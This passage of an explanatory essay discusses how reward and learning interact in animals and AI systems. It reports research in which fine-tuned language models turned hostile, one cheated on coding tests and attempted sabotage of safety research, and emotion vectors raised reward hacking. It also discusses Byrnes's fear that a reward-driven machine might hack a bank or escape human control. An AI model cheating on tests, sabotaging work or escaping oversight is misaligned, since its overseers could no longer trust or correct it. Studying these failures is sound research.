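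Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose a different way to save memory. They object that a reward function ties everything the agent learns to one fixed measure of what is good, so its values become unreliable when the reward or the world changes. Their simulated honey badger has no reward function. It has separate models of the terrain, its own hydration and its progress through a task, and it looks for plans likely to reach a goal without breaking a constraint, for example by dying of thirst.

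An "affordance function" connects these models by specifying which actions in which places affect hydration or the task. With 100 places, 10 levels of hydration and 8 stages of a task, a single combined model would have 100 × 10 × 8 = 8,000 situations, whereas the separate models have 100 + 10 + 8 = 118 in total. This works only when the world can be divided into separate parts like these. Even then, an agent can run out of memory for the terrain alone, and it then has to know which details are worth keeping.

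### How narrow the connection can be

These results require particular information to pass between the part of the agent that learns about the world and the part that chooses. They don't require hunger to change how the agent learns from what it observes. The part that chooses must always receive predictions, and the part that learns must always receive a copy of each command so that the agent can separate its own effects from other events. If actions can reveal something useful, the part that chooses must also receive the uncertainty of the predictions. If the agent can't look at or remember everything, the part that learns must also receive some measure of what matters.

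A warehouse robot illustrates how little information the world model and the controller need to exchange. Suppose the robot is choosing among ten actions and its goals concern charge, temperature and parcels delivered. For each action, the world model sends the controller a predicted amount and a variance for each of the three quantities, which makes 60 numbers. The controller sends back the chosen action and two sets of three weights. One set depends on the robot's current needs and determines where its camera points. The other reflects its likely needs over its whole working life and determines what it stores. That makes 67 numbers for each decision, even if the world model contains a billion. The controller can calculate an exploration bonus from the variances, so adding one doesn't require sending any more numbers.

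These numbers will not always be enough. A mean and a variance cannot fully describe a gamble between two very different outcomes, and separate variances do not show whether two risks tend to occur together. In such cases, the controller might need a few complete predicted outcomes for each action instead of averages. The three weights also cover only the needs that the designer anticipated. Passing more information between the two parts would not recover what the robot had already discarded about other needs.

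## What happens when engineers keep reward and learning apart

Most AI systems already keep reward and learning apart in their code. DQN, an agent that DeepMind built to play Atari games, gets its reward from the game's score, while a neural network estimates how much reward each action will lead to. As Gaspard explains in *GREMLIN* (2026), training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the next situation:

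$$\text{target for } Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, and the last term is the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The designer specifies what she wants only through $r$. She can replace the rule that produces $r$ without changing the rest of the program, which is why the same learning algorithm can master either chess or Go.

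The trained network, by contrast, combines what the agent has learned about the game with what the game rewards in a single number for each move. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean a reward of 0.81 straight away or a reward of 1 two moves later, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Nobody can recover what the agent has learned and what the game rewards from that number alone.

Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of mostly human writing, without any reward. In post-training, developers teach it to respond as a helpful assistant. They often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then use the reward model's scores to train the language model further. The two networks can be stored on different machines, but training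 on the scores still changes the same weights that hold the grammar and geography learned in pretraining.

The learning rule from the cake example shows what follows from sharing weights. Training on situation A changes the response to situation B by

$$\Delta p_B = \eta\,(t - p_A)\sum_i x_i^A x_i^B$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the responses to the two situations, $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are their inputs, $t$ is the target for A, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose that a request for medical advice activates one input for "advice" and another for "medicine", and a request for financial advice activates "advice" and "money". With $\eta$ at 0.5 and an error of 1, a single medical lesson raises the response to the medical request by 1 and the response to the financial one by 0.5. A request for a poem that activates neither of the medical inputs doesn't change.

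Although large networks are far more complicated than this, they also generalise through shared features. Developers rely on this generalisation because they can't train a model on every question people will ask. But they can't easily predict what else a lesson will change.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. According to the press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from Nature Asia, they used 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

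The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and others recommended violence as a way to make quick money. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the team had selected. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about its writer's intentions.

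Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, not just with training on written examples. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes an Anthropic model whose training led it to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it attempted sabotage.

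How much a model changes depends heavily on the model and the data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their measure for each behaviour was

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

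where $r$ is the share of relevant answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent gives 0.5, because it covers half of the distance to the maximum. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the models ranged from 0.565 to 0.001, with no clear relation to their size. The lowest score may partly reflect the training method, which reached only some parts of that model's unusual architecture.

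Deception rose in every model, though by only 0.005 in the most resistant one. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, so its increases look larger under the formula than they would in percentage points. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 but produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, so those questions did not detect all of the changes.

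These models mostly kept their abilities. In six of the eight, the average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions changed by less than two percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest rise in bad behaviour, at 0.306, but its average score fell by only 1.7 points. Its answers also became incoherent more often. Training can evidently change how a model treats people much more than it changes the model's abilities, even though the same network produces both.

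Domingues and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which puts everything the model learns during fine-tuning into a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights untouched. An engineer can undo the training completely by deleting the added weights. But while those weights are in place, they can affect the model's answers on any subject, even though they are stored separately.

### A persona or a matter of distance?

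Researchers disagree about why the misalignment spreads. Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning and found several features that resemble "personas". A "toxic persona" feature had the most control over misaligned behaviour. On this account, bad training examples make the model more likely to answer as a malicious character, which then affects its answers on every subject.

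Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a model with 14 billion weights the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

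This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in that one model. But removing the pattern also stopped the model learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so Nadaf did not separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. The security-course control didn't work as expected either. Models trained on it gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for models trained on plain insecure code.

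*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the persona account. The researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to receive more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is roughly what the simple learning rule predicts. But they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from each model's best layer, so the harmfulness of a single answer is harder to predict than this figure suggests.

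They also found no single pattern of activity that controls bad behaviour. Bad medical advice and bad financial advice caused similar changes in activity, but the changes caused by bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. The form of the data mattered too, since the effect was about half as large when the same content was written as code instead of advice.

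Despite their dispute, both accounts trace the spread to features the model had before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise report that a model's activity before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. If pretraining has grouped reckless doctors with reckless bankers, fine-tuning on one will affect the other, whether or not "persona" is a good name for the group.

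How long the damage lasts is less clear. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found an even quicker recovery, but much of it depended on differences in the length of the training answers. After equalising the lengths, researchers could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

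Pretraining also gives language models representations of emotion, which can affect their choices. Representing emotions should help a model predict human writing, because a desperate character acts differently from a calm one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave a characteristic pattern, or vector, for that emotion.

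The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

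The vectors also affected the model's behaviour. In some coding tasks, the model could not pass the tests honestly but could cheat by exploiting a flaw in them, which researchers call reward hacking. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced activity along the "desperate" vector, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time. When they increased it by the same amount, the model cheated about 70 per cent of the time, sometimes without any wording in its output that suggested desperation. Reducing "calm" also led to more cheating.

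Most of this structure seems to come from pretraining. The activity of the model's emotion vectors before post-training was strongly correlated with their activity afterward, at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training mainly made the activity more subdued, increasing "brooding" and reducing "playful" activity.

Learning and motivation overlap in Claude, even though it has no hypothalamus, hormones or gut, because the representation that helps it predict a desperate character can also influence how it does its own job. Nobody designed an emotion module for Claude, but emotion concepts influence many of its decisions, much as Pessoa recommends for robots.

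This doesn't show that an intelligent agent needs such representations. The model learned from people's writing, and a program that learns only from chess positions wouldn't need to represent desperation. In the coding tasks, the model behaved better with less "desperate" activity. Because the experiments forced the activity up or down, they show that it can change behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

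The comparison with animals is loose in other ways too. Hunger persists until an animal eats, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, which may be a user's or a fictional character's. The team says the results do not imply that the model feels anything. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in language models can teach us about those in brains.

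### Learning rules found by search

Language models inherit a lot from people, so a search for new learning rules could show more directly whether reward and learning tend to mix when evolution has played no part. In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described such a search. They used a second neural network as the rule for updating an agent, rather than writing the rule themselves. It took in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, then set targets for the agent's future actions and predictions. The researchers trained many agents in different games and repeatedly adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward.

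The agents had to make some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. As the rule improved, these predictions began to carry information about large rewards in the near future and about how random the agent's own choices would be. The second kind of information describes the agent's own behaviour rather than the game or the reward, and the agent can apparently learn from it. The first version of the rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games and also worked in unfamiliar games. Disco103, which was learned from 103 games, did better than many rules written by people.

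Disco103 agents keep value and policy (the rule for choosing actions) partly apart. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes separate outputs for the two, with value trained on its own objective. But both outputs draw on shared layers of the same network, so training on value can change the features that the policy uses.

The researchers had provided the value output, so the search didn't discover this arrangement by itself. But *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier paper by Oh and others, determined what agents should predict through a search, which found its own alternative to a value function. This suggests that estimates of future reward, or something that serves the same purpose, are useful to reward-driven learners whatever their history.

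Luo found another kind of mixing in Disco103, which keeps a running memory of an agent's training and uses it to adjust how the agent learns next. In a simple game of catching a falling object, agents with this memory learned well when Luo multiplied every reward by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after each update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. So past experience, including the size of past rewards, can usefully affect how an agent learns.

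Such a memory has to stay adjustable. Luo took the memory of an agent trained with large rewards and gave it to new agents whose rewards were a million times smaller. Agents that could update this memory scored 0.53 on average, where 1 is perfect play, and those that could not scored 0.02. A person's learning may also depend on what rewards they are used to, but an engineer can reset an agent's memory whenever the scale of its rewards changes.

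Biological history played no part in the search, but people designed the games and decided which signals the rule could read. Gaspard replaced those games with 16 generated by random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games he tested, including six designed by people, but agents using it did worse than DQN on most of them. None of these searches gave agents bodily needs, so they can't show whether hunger should affect learning. They do show that some connections between reward and learning are useful for reasons unrelated to how brains evolved.

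### What a separate reward is good for

When the reward is ordinary code, people can read, test and rewrite it before training begins, which is harder to do with a rat's taste for salt. In one coding task, for example, Claude had to add up lists of numbers faster than an honest method could, and most of the test lists rose in equal steps. The cheating solution checked about ten numbers and, if they fitted the pattern, used a formula for the whole list. An engineer who reads the tests can see the problem and add a list that breaks the pattern at the eleventh number.

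A reward model is harder to read because it is also a trained network. Engineers can still test it on thousands of prepared answers and replace it if it fails, but replacing it doesn't change an agent it has already trained. Suppose a parcel robot has learned a value of 1 for a shortcut, and its owner changes the shortcut's reward to 0. If each attempt corrects a tenth of the error, the shortcut's value is still $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ after ten attempts and falls below 0.1 only after 22. Designs that store predicted outcomes separately from their current worth avoid this delay.

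The delay is longer for most language models, because developers stop using the reward model after training. An animal's brainstem keeps sending signals for life, so a rat short of salt changes its behaviour at once. If a developer discovers that a reward model has favoured flattery, correcting the reward model has no effect on users until she retrains the language model. She could instead have a separate program check each answer before it reaches a user. That would add some of the continuous correction that the brain provides, without mixing the reward into the language model's weights.

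Keeping reward and learning strictly apart can also leave out useful information. A reward function without access to the agent's uncertainty can't reward exploration, and a learning rule that ignores the usual size of rewards may fail when the scale changes. Engineers can add these connections one at a time and measure what each contributes. They have much less control over how lessons spread inside the trained network, which is where most of the problems in the fine-tuning experiments arose.

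### Byrnes's three groups of drives

Engineers who can choose the reward also have to decide which drives an intelligent machine should have. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possibilities into three groups. The first is whatever general intelligence requires, where he lists curiosity, an inborn tendency to attend to people and language, and signals that help set up the learning subsystem, for example by determining which parts of it receive the main reward. He puts a question mark on each of the three.

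The second group contains every other human drive, from hunger and disgust to awe and the social instincts. The third contains drives that no animal has. For example, a programmer could reward a machine for increasing a company's bank balance or inventing a better solar cell. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants would also belong in this group, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to implement it.

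Byrnes expects developers to combine the first group with the third. Human social instincts would take years to understand, whereas a reward for a rising bank balance takes a few lines of code and would work well at first. That reward would fail once the machine was capable enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. He fears that such a machine might also try to escape human control so that people couldn't stop it from pursuing its goal.

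Byrnes thinks social instincts underlie people's concern for others but are unnecessary for intelligence. He points to sociopaths, people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and S.M., a woman without an amygdala who has few negative social emotions. He argues that all of them have general intelligence, though their social instincts differ widely. Sociopaths can answer questions about honour and justice correctly without caring about either. Byrnes compares moral advice to telling someone they ought to put pebbles in their ears. They can keep asking why, but no answer will motivate them unless it appeals to something they already care about.

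The examples only partly support the first half of this argument. They show that intelligence can develop despite many differences in social instincts, but not that it could develop without those instincts. Byrnes notes that the sociopaths he knew were more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also grew up among people with ordinary social instincts, who taught them language and mathematics. S.M. is an awkward example for his theory because he assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem, so her inborn social drives might be intact but unable to affect her in the usual way.

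Machines, however, don't have to grow up in a family. A language model can learn from the writing of millions of people without any drive to seek their company. This makes it more plausible that an engineer could leave out the social instincts, although the machine would still benefit from the cooperation those instincts made possible.

The second half, that concern for others must rest on an inborn drive, faces a philosophical objection. In the Kantian tradition, recognising that an act is wrong can itself be a reason not to do it, without any instinct. Byrnes takes no position on whether moral facts exist. He argues only that knowing them wouldn't move an agent with no drive to act on them. The simulated agents that helped a partner only when its distress worsened their own condition are a small piece of evidence for his view.

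Claude's low score for defrauding the elderly is harder to explain with Byrnes's scheme. Nobody gave the model an inborn social drive, and its choices were already similar before post-training, apart from a weaker aversion to harmful tasks. It seems to have learned from human writing which activities people approve of, and to choose accordingly. Byrnes's claim is about brain-like machines that learn mainly from reward, so this doesn't directly refute it. The fine-tuning experiments with 6,000 examples of bad code also suggest that concern learned this way can be fragile. Human social instincts may be harder to change, though nobody has run a comparable experiment on people.

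### Is a mind without old drives safe?

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist, divides the brain much as Byrnes does but reaches the opposite conclusion about safety. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world that has no goals or values. He attributes greed and the urge for self-preservation to what he calls the old brain. As Byrnes paraphrases him, a machine that copied only the neocortex would be as harmless as a map.

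Byrnes accepts that a learning system alone might do nothing dangerous, but he replies that people want machines that act, so they will attach some source of motivation to it. Safety then depends on what they attach, and Hawkins says little about how to design that part. Hawkins also describes "we", the intelligent model in the neocortex, as trapped by an ignorant old brain that could ruin our plans for a better future. Byrnes says this contradicts Hawkins's own view, because a model without goals would have no such plans.

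Byrnes is right that a safe part doesn't guarantee a safe machine. But both men locate motivation outside the learned model, and language models show that this doesn't always keep motives out of the machine's behavior. Unlike a map of a city, a model of human writing has to represent what people want to predict what they will do. If a company connects such a model to its bank account and carries out whatever the model predicts a desperate trader would do next, the trader's motives will determine how the company's money is used, even though the company has added no reward function or drive.
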